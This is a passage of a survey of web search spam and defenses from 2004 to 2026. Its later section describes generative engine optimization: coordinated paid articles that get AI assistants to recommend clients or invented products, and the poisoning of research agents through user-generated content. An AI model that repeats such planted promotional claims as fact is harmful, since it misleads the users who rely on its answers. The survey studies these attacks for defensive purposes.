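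Spammers also acquired links from honest sites, which could raise their pages' TrustRank scores. Becchetti and colleagues mention that link farms could get these links by buying advertising or expired domains, and field studies in the following decade found large numbers of hacked sites. But calling any of this a reply to TrustRank would be a guess, because PageRank already rewarded links from important sites, spammers were buying expired domains by 2005, and outsiders could not tell which search engines, if any, used trust scores.

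The cloaking study missed servers that recognized crawlers by their network addresses, a method spammers were already using. All the study's requests came from a university's network, so such a server would have treated them as coming from ordinary visitors. The 82.7% in the table is therefore a share of only the cloaking that depended on the crawler's name. The classifier missed a directory page that hid its extra keywords in alt text, because none of its measurements covered that field.

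Other replies existed only as predictions by the people who built the defenses:

- Against text classifiers, Becchetti and colleagues suggested that a spammer could copy an entire website and change a few links on each page. The makers of the text classifier thought that adding common words to meaningless pages would fool one of their measures, though hardly all of them.
- Against link classifiers, a spammer could build a farm whose link statistics match those of normal sites. Becchetti and colleagues expected this to cost more than copying text, particularly if the farm had to span several domains.
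- Against cloaking detection, a spammer could show the crawler only two or three extra words. The page would pass the first filter but would match few additional queries.

The last two replies would have left the spammer worse off than before the defense, even if they had worked every time. Copying a website costs so little that doing so would hardly have changed the economics of spam.

### What a fixed benchmark leaves out

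The early studies each used their own labeled pages, which made their results hard to compare. WEBSPAM-UK2006 was meant to solve this, and was the first public collection to combine page text, links and labels from a large group of judges. It covered 77.9 million pages from about 11,400 British sites. Researchers can use it to compare classifiers on the same pages, but the results only show how well the classifiers recognize spam from May 2006.

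They can't find out how well either classifier would work a year after a search engine adopted it, because the spammers whose pages are in the collection had never encountered these classifiers. Once a classifier is in use, the spammers it catches lose their traffic and either give up or change their pages. The pages in the collection stay the same, so a classifier that spammers have learned to evade still gets its old score there. The detection rates in the table therefore describe only the share of spam a classifier blocks when it is first introduced, before spammers respond.

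The way researchers assemble such collections can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. The WEBSPAM-UK2006 judges called 11% of sites borderline and could not classify another 5%. The final labels included only sites on which both judges agreed, plus domains that the organizers assumed to be honest, such as those of the police and the government. Leaving out the other sites is sensible for training, but a spammer who wants to escape a filter will try to make a site look borderline.

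The cloaking study had a different problem, because pages from the same site could end up in both the training and test sets. When the researchers found a cloaked page, they added all the other cloaked pages from its site, then divided the pages at random between the two sets. The classifier detected 85% of the cloaked pages in this test and 82.7% in the separate directory test.

Benchmarks also don't measure how easily spammers can adapt to a defense or how much work it takes to maintain. On WEBSPAM-UK2006, adding text measures to a link classifier cut the share of honest sites wrongly flagged from 9.0% to 5.7% and left detection almost unchanged. But Becchetti and colleagues considered text measures easier to defeat than link measures, so much of that gain could disappear if spammers respond by copying honest sites. The makers of the cloaking detector expected to retrain it periodically,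 which means collecting and labeling new examples for as long as it is in use.

### A model of a filter and an evader

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with gains and costs. Their experiments used email, for which labeled data was easy to get, but they listed web search among the fields with the same kind of arms race.

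The filter in their model is naive Bayes, then the standard method for email. For each word i in a message, it compares how often the word occurs in spam and in honest mail, and it adds up the results:

score = log [ P(spam)/P(honest) ] + Σ log [ P(word i | spam)/P(word i | honest) ]

If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. The threshold depends on how much worse it is to block an honest message than to let spam through.

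Each change a spammer makes to a message has a cost. Some changes, such as adding a word common in legitimate mail, lower the score a lot, while others hardly affect it. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message earns. Otherwise the spammer sends the message unchanged and the filter catches it. Dalvi and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds this cheapest set to any desired precision.

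The filter then replies. When a message x′ arrives, it asks which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the spammer would turn into x′

A message with just enough innocent words to fall below the old threshold now looks suspicious, because a disguised spam message would look exactly like that.

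One of the two test collections contained 2,412 honest messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The researchers set the value of a delivered message at 20 and the cost of adding or replacing a word at 1. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking honest mail, the results were as follows:

| Spammer's move | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects the move |
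|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 481 | not tested |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

The ordinary filter caught 80% of the spam in the unaltered messages, a rate similar to those of the web classifiers. It caught none after the spammer responded once, a drop that a benchmark would not have measured.

The results depend a good deal on which side moves last. In the middle column the spammer does, and the filter fails almost completely. In the right-hand column the filter moves last, and it recovers all the ground lost to added words and much of the ground lost to synonyms. This new filter is built with knowledge of the spammer's method, costs and gains, while the spammer plans against the ordinary filter and does not suspect that it will change. The experiment shows how much either side gains by moving last, but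 not which side would do so in practice.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds with the spammer adding words, and it never settled. Once the filter learned that the added words were signs of spam, the spammer switched to others. The filter then stopped counting the first set as signs of spam, and the spammer went back to it, so the filter's results alternated between two levels. In every round, the filter that anticipated the spammer did better than an ordinary one, though the researchers had simplified the game by having the spammer always plan against an ordinary filter.

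Dalvi and colleagues proved that one version of the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. In this version, each change to a message has a cost to the spammer of either one unit or infinity. The theorem establishes only that an equilibrium exists, and which side does well there depends on the costs and gains. They left open whether an equilibrium exists for more general costs.

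Two further assumptions limit what the model can predict. The first is that the filter learns from examples the spammer has not touched, which caption poisoning violates by definition. The second is that each side knows everything about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter, and studied how an attacker could learn enough to get past it. They found efficient methods for doing this against filters that add up weighted features, as naive Bayes does, and demonstrated them on real spam data. A web spammer can experiment similarly by changing a page and watching whether its ranking changes.

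## Field measurements of search defences, 2010 to 2016

Researchers have to watch live search results to learn how spammers respond to a defence. Between 2010 and 2014, several groups ran large numbers of searches, in some cases every day for years. They followed the links and noted what changed after Google altered its ranking or a brand owner seized a domain. Most of the spam they found was on hacked sites, which gave attackers good rankings they had not earned.

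### Spam on hacked sites

In 2011, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, described how such a scheme works. An attacker breaks into a site that already ranks well and adds code that treats three kinds of visitors differently:

- Crawlers receive the site's own text mixed with links to other sites that the attacker wants to promote.
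- People who click on a search result for a drug go straight to an online pharmacy, often by way of an intermediate site. The code recognizes them by the referrer, a field in which the browser reports the previous page. At the time, this included the search terms.
- Everyone else, including the site's owner, sees the original page.

This is cloaking on someone else's site, and the attacker also gets the use of whatever PageRank and trust that site has earned.

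The researchers started with one query, "no prescription vicodin", and collected the drug phrases shown to crawlers by infected sites and by the pharmacies those sites promoted. They repeated this until they had 218 queries. They ran all of them daily from April to October 2010 and for about ten more weeks from November, recording up to 64 results for each. About a third of the results came from more than 7,000 infected hosts that redirected visitors to a few hundred pharmacies. In the first six months, the results included 2,129 illicit pharmacies and nine legitimate ones. The average number of infected domains in a day's results rose from 580 in early May to 895 in late January.

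The queries came from the attackers' own material, so these figures describe searches that attackers had chosen to manipulate and don't apply to search in general. The researchers also counted every redirect to an unrelated site as an attack. This probably caused little error, since 93% of the redirecting sites either had a drug name in the chain of addresses or shared a destination with at least ten others.

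The median infection lasted 47 days, counted until the site stopped redirecting or dropped out of the results, and 16% of the sites lasted for the whole six months. Sites with a PageRank of 7 or more on Google's public scale had a median of 153 days, compared with 17 for sites that scored 0. Some of this difference arises because high-ranking pages stay in the results longer anyway. Few people seem to have been looking for the infections, since 95% of the infected domains were on none of the three blacklists the researchers checked, one of which was Google's.

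Other attackers used hacked sites to spread malicious software. In *deSEO*, John, Yu and colleagues analysed one such attack, which began in August 2010 and lasted about ten weeks. It ran on about 5,000 online shops whose software had security holes that had been public for years. On each shop, a script created pages for about 8,000 popular search phrases. It filled each page with snippets and pictures from search results for that phrase and added 45 links to similar pages. Crawlers visited nearly 85% of the shops within a day of the break-in. The pages needed no cloaking because they redirected visitors only when the mouse moved, and crawlers don't move a mouse. Redirected visitors saw a fake virus scan that urged them to install the attackers' program.

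The researchers estimated that the attack brought more than 81,000 visits to the fake scan. Traffic fell sharply after September 2, probably because browsers had started to block the server that forwarded the visitors. The attackers moved the server to another domain on September 7, and the traffic came back.

To find similar attacks, John and colleagues built a detector that first examined only web addresses. It looked for sites that had suddenly acquired addresses in a new format containing search phrases, and grouped sites whose new addresses looked alike. It then sampled 100 pages per group and kept the groups in which nearly all pages had the same number of links, a sign that one script had written them. That left fewer than 20 groups for a person to check. Address patterns from the malicious groups matched at least one top result in 36% of the sampled searches on Google and Bing. Neither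 Google's Safe Browsing list nor Internet Explorer blocked these links at the time.

The 36% is a share of searches, so the share of individual results that were malicious was lower. Like the earlier classifiers' detection rates, this figure comes from a detector that attackers had never encountered. With small changes to their script, they could have varied the form of the addresses or the number of links per page.

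### Panda, Penguin and the drug searches

In February 2011 Google introduced Panda, a ranking change that demoted low-quality sites in favor of sites with original content. Google (2011) reported that the change affected almost 12% of U.S. queries. When the company extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide that April, it also began using data on which sites users had blocked. These signals affected about 2% of U.S. queries.

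The drug searches provide an outside measurement of Panda's effect on one kind of spam. In *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014) continued their earlier work until September 2013 and collected over 5 million results in all. They compared the 30 days before each change with the 30 days after it. After Panda, the share of results that redirected to another site fell by 2.3%, and the share of blog and forum spam fell by 2.7%. The benefit lasted a little over two months. Redirecting results began to increase steeply in May, and their share was 15.5% higher in June than in April. The researchers concluded from the timing that attackers had found a way around the new ranking, but they did not identify what the attackers had changed.

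Code on hacked sites used the search terms in the referrer to pick out people looking for drugs. Google gradually removed those terms between October 2011 and March 2012, but the share of redirecting results was 9.9% higher after the change than before it. Some of this increase may reflect better measurement, because on April 9, 2012 the researchers' crawler began recognizing a newer type of redirect that used cookies.

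Google had announced the new referrer policy early so that legitimate sites could prepare, which also gave attackers time to adapt. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker reconstructed the revision history of the software behind one network of hacked sites. The October 28, 2011 version redirected visitors from any Google service, a change the researchers attribute to the new policy. This is much stronger evidence of adaptation than a rise in a graph because it links a specific revision to a specific defense.

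Redirecting results grew from around 30% of the total in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012, then fell by roughly 20 percentage points in 2013. By January 2013 Firefox, Safari and Chrome had all switched to encrypted searches by default, so most visitors from desktop browsers arrived without search terms in the referrer. Leontiadis and colleagues considered this a plausible but unproven cause of the fall. They also checked whether attackers had switched to redirects that the crawler missed, but these made up at most 7% of all results in 2013, too few to explain the drop. Direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common whenever redirects became rarer, so many searchers still reached such pharmacies.

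From the end of November 2011, Google's limits on automated queries restricted the researchers to about 64 of their 218 queries a day and 16 to 32 results for each. They resampled the older data to make it comparable with the later data.

Google launched Penguin, a second major change, on April 24, 2012. Google (2012) wrote that it would lower the ranking of sites that violated its quality guidelines, but declined to disclose the signals involved. Search Engine Roundtable inferred from Google's examples that Penguin targeted keyword stuffing and spun articles. Half a year later, Search Engine Land judged in *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012) that Penguin had mainly affected sites with too many low-quality links pointing to them.

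Google estimated that Penguin noticeably changed the results of about 3.1% of queries in English and a larger share in languages with more spam. This estimate doesn't measure how much spam disappeared. Matt Cutts, who led Google's work on web spam, explained that replacing the tenth result might not count as noticeable, while a change in the top five would be more noticeable.

For more than four years, Penguin ran as a series of separate updates. The five after the launch each affected between less than 0.1% and 2.3% of queries, and the last of them came in October 2014, almost two years before the next version. Spammers whose links survived one update could expect to profit from them until the next, and sites that had cleaned up their links had to wait until then to recover.

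On September 23, 2016, Google made Penguin part of its core ranking system, where it runs continuously. The new version also ignores bad links instead of demoting the site they lead to. An ignored link is worth no more to a spammer than one with the nofollow label, while under the old rule a bad link could lower the target site's existing ranking. Spammers therefore risked less with each link they planted, but lost the safe period between updates.

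There is little independent evidence that Penguin had a lasting effect. The drug study covers its launch, and redirecting results kept increasing for several months afterward. However, Leontiadis and colleagues did not test Penguin, and hacked sites were not Penguin's main target. The other field studies also followed hacked sites or counterfeit stores, so none compared ordinary link farms before and after April 2012. Penguin may have made link farms much less profitable, but evidence of this would have to come from Google.

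### Demotion, warning labels and seized domains

In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues measured defences by their effect on sales of counterfeit luxury goods, because rankings matter to spammers only for the customers they bring in. From November 2013 to July 2014, they ran 100 queries a day for each of sixteen brands or product types, such as Louis Vuitton and sunglasses, and examined the top 100 results. They found 2.7 million results that led through 27,000 hacked or purpose-built "doorway" sites to 7,484 stores. In the five worst categories, 31% to 42% of the top 100 results led to such stores at the peak.

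The researchers trained a classifier to use HTML code to identify which stores and doorways belonged to the same campaign. It assigned 58% of these results to 52 campaigns and was right 86.8% of the time on labeled pages held back from training.

The researchers estimated sales from the stores' order numbers, which went up by one with each order. If an order placed one week has number 500 and another placed the next week has number 540, other customers have started 39 orders in between. The researchers started 1,408 orders at 290 stores and abandoned them before paying. Real customers could also back out after receiving a number, so the method gives an upper limit on sales, but it still shows when sales rise or fall. The operators of 647 stores had left their visitor statistics public, so the researchers could read the traffic directly.

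| Intervention | Reach | Delay | Effect on orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion in Google's results | Not visible from outside | Not visible from outside | Orders tended to fall when a campaign's results became rarer |
| "This site may be hacked" label | 2.5% of results leading to the stores | 13–32 days on average | No clear effect |
| Seizure of a store's domain | 3.9% of stores | 48–68 days on average | An immediate fall at the one seized store with order data, but orders continued after it changed domains |

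Thorough demotion appeared to work. In December 2013, results from a large campaign the researchers called KEY suddenly became rare, and Google labeled half of those that remained. Orders slowed soon afterward, and the campaign's stores stopped processing purchases. The researchers could not tell whether Google had demoted the sites or the campaign had stopped promoting them, so the case is better evidence that sales depended on visibility than of what Google achieved. A partial demotion may do little. For most of March 2014, another campaign had almost no results in the top ten but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high.

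The warning labels had less chance of working. Google usually attached them only to a site's home page, but the results that led to counterfeit stores were often for other pages. Labeling every such result on the sites Google already knew were hacked would have raised coverage from 2.5% to about 3.7%. Most of the unlabeled results were therefore on sites it had not identified. Users could also click through a labeled result without further obstacle, unlike a result flagged for malicious software.

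Brand owners relied on the courts, and two firms acting for them seized almost 40,000 store domains in about two years, but only 290 were among the stores the researchers saw in search results. The campaigns had spare domains ready and redirected the doorways of 187 of the 290 seized stores to them, on average within 7 days for one firm's seizures and 15 days for the other's. The brand owners later seized 81 of the replacements. In February 2014, orders at a British store selling fake Abercrombie clothes dropped as soon as it lost its domain, but the campaign had a new domain in use within 24 hours.

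Some campaigns may have switched domains without waiting for a seizure. A store selling fake Chanel bags moved to its second domain at the end of June 2014. When the brand owner seized the first domain on July 11, the doorways were already sending visitors to the second. The store received 93,509 visits in July and August and made about one sale for every 151 visits.

The counterfeiters had also improved their cloaking. Instead of redirecting visitors, many doorway pages ran a script that displayed the store over the page in a frame as large as the browser window. The server could then send the same page to crawlers and customers, so comparing the two copies would show no difference. As with the earlier script redirects, a search engine has to run the page's scripts to detect the frame, but here it needs a complete browser. The change took the counterfeiters little effort and made detection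 more work for search engines.

### What attackers could replace

The harm a defence did to attackers depended mainly on how easily they could replace what it took away. Domains were the easiest to replace, since a new one cost a few dollars. *Search + Seizure* estimates that seizing one through the courts cost 50 to 100 times as much. Each seizure therefore cost the brand owner far more than it cost the store, unless the store lost many sales before it moved to a new domain.

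Hacked sites took more work to replace, but attackers kept replacing them. In the drug searches, the median time before an infected site was cleaned or dropped out of the results fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 in late 2013. An attacker who loses sites twice as fast has to hack new ones twice as fast to keep the same number running. Yet while this work was increasing, the number of infected hosts per 100 results rose from about 1 in 2010 to nearly 4 in late 2012. Attackers may also have changed their targets. University sites had been especially slow to recover, and once they caught up with the average in mid-2011, infections began to last longer on .org sites.

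*Juice* describes one of these operations from the inside, a network of hacked sites known as GR. After about 40 attempts, the researchers found a site owner willing to send them the code that the attacker had installed. The code included a diagnostic page that they could use to confirm that a site belonged to the network. From October 2011 to June 2012, the network had 695 active sites on average and never more than 939. Over those nine months, only 1,497 different sites belonged to it in total, whereas networks that sent email spam could gain and lose thousands of computers a day.

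Wang, Savage and Voelker took this slow turnover as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on the network. Other details support this view. More than half of the sites that were eventually cleaned had been infected for over two months. The researchers told nearly 70 owners about the infection, and only seven removed it. The operator could also be careless without much harm to the network. A month after one software update, a third of the sites were still running older versions, and the network kept linking to almost all of the sites it had lost.

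Two things complicate this reading. First, the researchers measured the network's size after its best months. They had counted 3,822 of its sites in search results between April and September 2011. The operator may therefore have stopped replacing sites because they no longer earned enough. Second, the network faced more pressure in the search results than on the sites themselves. Of the sites that redirected searchers during those earlier months, 56% did so for less than a week, although the attacker's code could stay on a site much longer.

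At its peak, over ten days in April 2011, about two months after Panda, the network supplied 58% of all the cloaked results the researchers found for trending searches. When one of its results appeared for a new search term, the number for that term nearly tripled within 24 hours, while Google's warnings took more than 48 hours to start reducing them.

The operator's main source of income was harder to replace than domains or sites. Most visitors who clicked on GR's results went to fake antivirus programs, which apparently paid far better than anything else. In the summer of 2011 the FBI acted against that business, and the network's active results almost disappeared. The operator tried pirated films, malicious downloads, cheap software and paid clicks, but the network never returned to its earlier level of activity. It still had its hacked sites and its methods of raising their ranking,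 but it lacked a buyer for the traffic. This is a single case, and the researchers' search data no longer matched the network's targets after September 2011, but the decline had started well before then.

Attackers also depended on the servers that passed visitors from hacked sites to pharmacies. Only seven hosting networks regularly carried more than ten of these servers a day. When an American cloud provider apparently shut down the ones it hosted in 2013, some moved to a Dutch network. Leontiadis and colleagues argued that hosting companies would have to act together to have more effect, but they had no example of joint action to study. Payment may have been another weak point. *Search + Seizure* reports that test purchases from 16 counterfeit stores run by 12 campaigns went through just three banks, two in China and one in Korea.

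## Search spam in the age of machine-written pages, 2018 to 2026

The field studies of the early 2010s found most of their spam on hacked sites. Google says spam on hacked sites fell by 70% in 2021 and credits a machine-learning system called SpamBrain. Much of the spam researchers have studied since then is harder to define. It includes product reviews written to earn commissions and articles that marketing firms write for AI assistants to read.

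### SpamBrain and links that no longer count

Google launched SpamBrain in 2018 but did not use the name publicly until April 2022, according to Search Engine Land's *Google SpamBrain*. The company's announcements describe the system's results but include little about how it works. In its spam report for 2021, Google (2022) wrote that SpamBrain had identified nearly six times as many spam sites as in 2020. A year later, Google (2023) reported another fivefold increase and said that SpamBrain had become better at recognizing spam on the crawler's first visit, which allows Google to leave a page out of the index.

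These figures are Google's own and include only the spam its filter caught. Together they imply that detections grew almost thirtyfold in two years. Better detection alone can't explain this if Google was already catching more than about 4% of spam sites in 2020, because the same increase in the share caught would take it above 100%. In that case, the number of sites that Google counts as spam must also have grown.

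Google's other headline figure hardly changed. Google said that more than 99% of searches were free of spam in 2021, and more than 99% of visits from search in 2022. The announcements don't explain how Google judged this. Both figures also include the many searches in which people just want a well-known site, so they could stay above 99% even if the results for more profitable queries contained a lot of spam.

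In December 2022, Google began using SpamBrain against bought links. Google (2022) said the system could now recognize sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on, and that it would "neutralize" such links so they no longer pass on credit. This continued the shift from penalizing spam to ignoring it that Google had made with Penguin and explained in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (2016).

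When Google ignores a link instead of punishing it, the spammer learns less about the defense. Search Engine Roundtable (2022) noted that the change was not a manual action, which is a penalty that a Google employee imposes and the company reports to the site's owner. Someone who buys 50 links therefore isn't told which ones Google ignores and can only watch the site's ranking. The ranking also moves for many other reasons, so probing this defense is slow and expensive.

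### A year of product reviews

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) studied searches for product reviews, where spam pays well. Many reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks on them or buys something. A site whose pages rank highly can earn these commissions without testing any products.

The researchers turned two public lists of product categories into 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results for each on August 24, 2022, and then about every two weeks from October 26, 2022 to September 19, 2023. They used Startpage, which passes on Google's results, as well as Bing and DuckDuckGo, whose results closely resembled each other. They counted a page as an affiliate page if at least one of its links matched the address patterns of nine large affiliate networks.

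For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages by their text alone. They also examined 79 million English pages from ClueWeb22, a large collection of popular web pages. They manually sorted the sites that appeared most often into classes, including spam.

| Source of the pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages identified as reviews | Spam among the most frequent sites |
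|---|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% | 4 of 45 |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 14 of 62 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 19 of 62 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 1 of 30 |
| ClueWeb22 | 2.35% | 7% | not examined |

The gap between 29% and 2.35% makes Google look worse than it is. People who search for "best headphones" want reviews, and reviews are rare on the web as a whole. ChatNoir is a fairer comparison because it answered the same queries. If the share of affiliate pages rose only in proportion to the share of reviews, ChatNoir's 18% would correspond to about 25% on Google and 27% on Bing. Google's 29% is only slightly higher than that, while Bing's share is much higher. The calculation is rough because the researchers' method of recognizing reviews was right 79% of the time.

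On average, pages near the top of Google and Bing results had more affiliate links and longer, more repetitive text than pages further down. These averages for each position don't show that affiliate links or repetition raise a page's rank, and the researchers could not use them to predict where a particular page would appear.

Bevendorff and colleagues expected one of three patterns over the year. Spam could increase steadily, the engines could gain the upper hand, or spam could leave and re-enter the results as the advantage shifted between the two sides. They judged the third most likely. Spam sites usually disappeared from Google's results soon after they arrived, especially within two weeks of a ranking update. A few, such as findthisbest.com, often vanished after an update and later returned. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained some of their lost ground.

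Many of the spam sites began as plausible review sites and later switched to publishing masses of product listings scraped from Amazon. Some had probably been sold or hijacked, so their earlier reputation may have helped them. Most no longer existed by the end of the study.

The researchers write in their introduction that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game", but their results are more favorable to the engines. Google's updates had mostly short-lived effects, yet its results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing improved more, from a worse position. Among the pages it returned, the 95th percentile for number of affiliate links fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. The researchers could not tell whether Bing had cracked down or had merely benefited when Google's updates drove some spam sites out of business. The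 pages' vocabulary became less varied on all the engines, which suggests that the quality of the text did not improve.

Google's largest improvement, which is also the hardest to explain, came between the first collection in August 2022 and the second in October. Bevendorff and colleagues linked it to one update in August and another in September. But Google's Search Status Dashboard, a public log of ranking changes, lists two more updates in the same period, one to the core ranking system and one against spam, and the effects of the four updates can't be separated using only two collections. A change at Google was probably still the cause, because affiliate links on Bing kept increasing until about January.

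The study covers one commercial genre, almost entirely in English, and uses affiliate links as a proxy for spam. Honest reviewers use such links too, and the proxy misses worthless pages that earn money from advertisements. Even people found the sites hard to classify. The two researchers who sorted them agreed on only 76%, and when they disagreed they chose the class more favorable to the site.

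### The rules of March 2024

Google faced the same difficulty when it wrote rules. In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), it announced three new spam policies:

- Scaled content abuse means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. An older policy had covered automatically generated text. The new one applies to pages by people, software or both, because Google could not always tell whether software alone had produced a poor page.
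- Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed domain to rank with its former reputation. Google's example is a medical site's old address that now hosts casino pages.
- Site reputation abuse means placing an outsider's pages on an established site, with little oversight from its owner, to benefit from that site's ranking. Google gave site owners until May 5, 2024 to prepare for this rule.

Spammers were buying expired domains by 2005, some 19 years before Google gave the practice its own policy, although Google may have acted against it earlier under other rules. All three policies depend on the purpose of a page. An observer who sees only the purchase of an old domain can't tell whether the buyer intends abuse or a new site for human readers.

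In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google also warned that offenders who moved their pages to another established site could break the same rule there. Moving them to a new domain was far less likely to cause a problem, because the domain would have no reputation to exploit. Google's current policies treat using new sites or subdomains to continue a violation as circumvention, for which Google may remove larger parts of a site from its results.

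Legal pressure later partly weakened Google's site reputation policy in Europe. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*, the European Commission opened formal proceedings over the policy on November 13, 2025, under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms. The Commission had found that Google demoted news publishers whose sites carried content from commercial partners, according to a news report on Euronext. The publishers regarded these partnerships as legitimate business, but Google called the practice "parasite SEO" in a statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe*.

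Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that from August 30, 2026, manual actions under the policy would no longer affect searchers in the European Economic Area. Google may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site and rank it on its own merits. The section does not lose the main site's ranking signals immediately, so an outsider's pages can still benefit from them for a while. A search engine's defenses can evidently weaken even when spammers do nothing new. *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticized the change.

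Google's dashboard lists only one spam update in 2025, which took almost 27 days to complete. Three followed in March, June and August 2026, and each took less than three days. A fourth began on September 24 (Southern, 2026, *Google Rolls Out September 2026 Spam Update Globally*) and ended on October 8 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*). More frequent updates leave spammers less time to recover in between, but they could also be a response to more spam. The dashboard gives only dates and durations, which don't show how clean the search results are.

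### Pages written for AI answers

An AI assistant with web search retrieves pages, passes them to a language model and returns a single answer with references. A spammer who gets a page into that set can influence the answer even if no person opens the page. Marketers call making content visible in such answers generative engine optimization, or GEO. Because the assistant retrieves the pages when a user asks a question, GEO does not require poisoning the model's training data.

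Much of what assistants retrieve comes from sites where anyone can post. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a finding by Mochizuki and colleagues that user-generated content supplies around 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos found that about 16% of the sources ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited on politics, health and the environment appeared to be AI-generated. Some of these texts were on official websites and may have been accurate, so the figure does not measure spam.

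The most detailed evidence of deliberate manipulation comes from China. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, paid a GEO firm to publish two articles about a company that did not exist. They then examined the accounts that posted the articles, collected the names of other products those accounts promoted, and searched three large publishing platforms for more accounts that promoted the same products. They assigned an account to the network if it showed at least one of three signs of coordination:

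- It promoted several clients.
- It shared titles with another account that promoted the same client.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

This led them to 3,755 accounts. They analyzed 1,985 of these and counted 466,357 articles that they judged to be paid promotion.

Few people read these accounts. On Bilibili, the platform the researchers studied most closely, the median account had nine followers. The articles mostly promoted ordinary goods such as skin cream and liver tablets. A typical one began with the question of which brand was best and then ranked several, with the client at the top. Such recommendation lists rose from 16% of the articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search.

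In October 2026, the researchers put nine shopping questions of the kind the network targeted to nine assistants, several times each. The answers cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of these. The share rises to 7.2% if copies on other sites are included, and to 20% if every page that named the client in question is included, though some of those pages were surely independent coverage. Wenxin, the search company Baidu's assistant, had the highest share, at 22% with copies included. 27% of its citations were to a publishing platform that Baidu runs.

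In a second test with 14 other questions, answers named the network's client in 52% of cases and a leading competitor in 68%. Some of the clients were known from other coverage, so this does not show that the articles worked. Clients that published more were not named more often. Answers were much more likely to name a client when they cited a page that named it (59% against 15% in the first test), but this is only a correlation.

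A television demonstration comes closer to showing cause and effect. In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights program showed a GEO service that, within days, got major assistants to recommend an invented product as the best of its kind. Because the product was invented, no real reputation could have explained the recommendation.

The network's titles changed after the broadcast. Openly ranked lists fell from 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' promotional articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, and titles that posed a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts that published promotions each month did not fall. One client, a bicycle brand, kept its ranked lists until early September and then replaced nearly all of them within days, mostly through accounts that were already promoting it. Some of the new articles warned readers that rankings were misleading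 before presenting the brand's "real" position. Tang and colleagues point out that the timing alone doesn't prove evasion, because the clients may have started buying something different.

### Whether the old defenses catch them

Most of the older defenses detect tricks that these articles don't need. They rank without a link farm, so link classifiers have little to detect. A cloaking detector would find no second version of the page. Each article reads like ordinary prose, and the platform that hosts it would already score well on a measure of trust such as TrustRank. Tests for duplicated text should catch some of them, since 14% of the titles the researchers compared had a near-identical match on another account.

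On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI-generated answers in search. PPC Land (2026) described this as an extension of existing rules that added no new ones. Google's site reputation policy exempts sites designed for user-generated content, but a separate rule covers spam that users post on them. Google still has to recognize such posts as spam, which is difficult when they resemble honest advice.

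Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, explain why the boundary between legitimate SEO and manipulation is unclear. Language models tend to favor text that closely matches the user's question, so a shop that claims to "sell the best and cheapest smartphones" has an advantage when someone asks for exactly that. Traditional SEO treats matching the words of a query as good practice, so a filter would have to check whether the claim is true.

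Tang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with some protection at Google. By the middle definition, the network supplied 3% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews and 5% in its AI Mode, compared with 22% for Wenxin. But Google's services also cited the three Chinese platforms much less often, so the lower shares may not mean that Google detected the articles. In one case, however, Wenxin repeated the network's claim that the bicycle brand was the "king" of its market, while an AI Overview gave that title to an established rival and attributed the brand's claim to commercial promotion.

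Dedicated defenses are at an early stage. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) tests protections against GEO pages that spread misinformation and finds existing safeguards largely ineffective. A simple baseline defense made the attacks substantially less successful and left the answers almost as useful.

Tang and colleagues recommend looking at accounts instead of single articles, because the network changed its titles but kept its publishing habits. On Bilibili, accounts that promoted the same client did so in the same weeks about twice as often as chance would predict. Certain pairs of accounts copied titles across platforms, typically within about half an hour. In a hand-labeled sample of only 72 accounts, the researchers' rule for recognizing network accounts found 92.3% of them, and 92.3% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the network. The operators of these accounts had no known reason to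 hide their coordination, however. They could post at random intervals or vary their titles, as the builders of link farms could make their links less regular. This would slow their campaigns by an unknown amount.

### Search defenses by four measures

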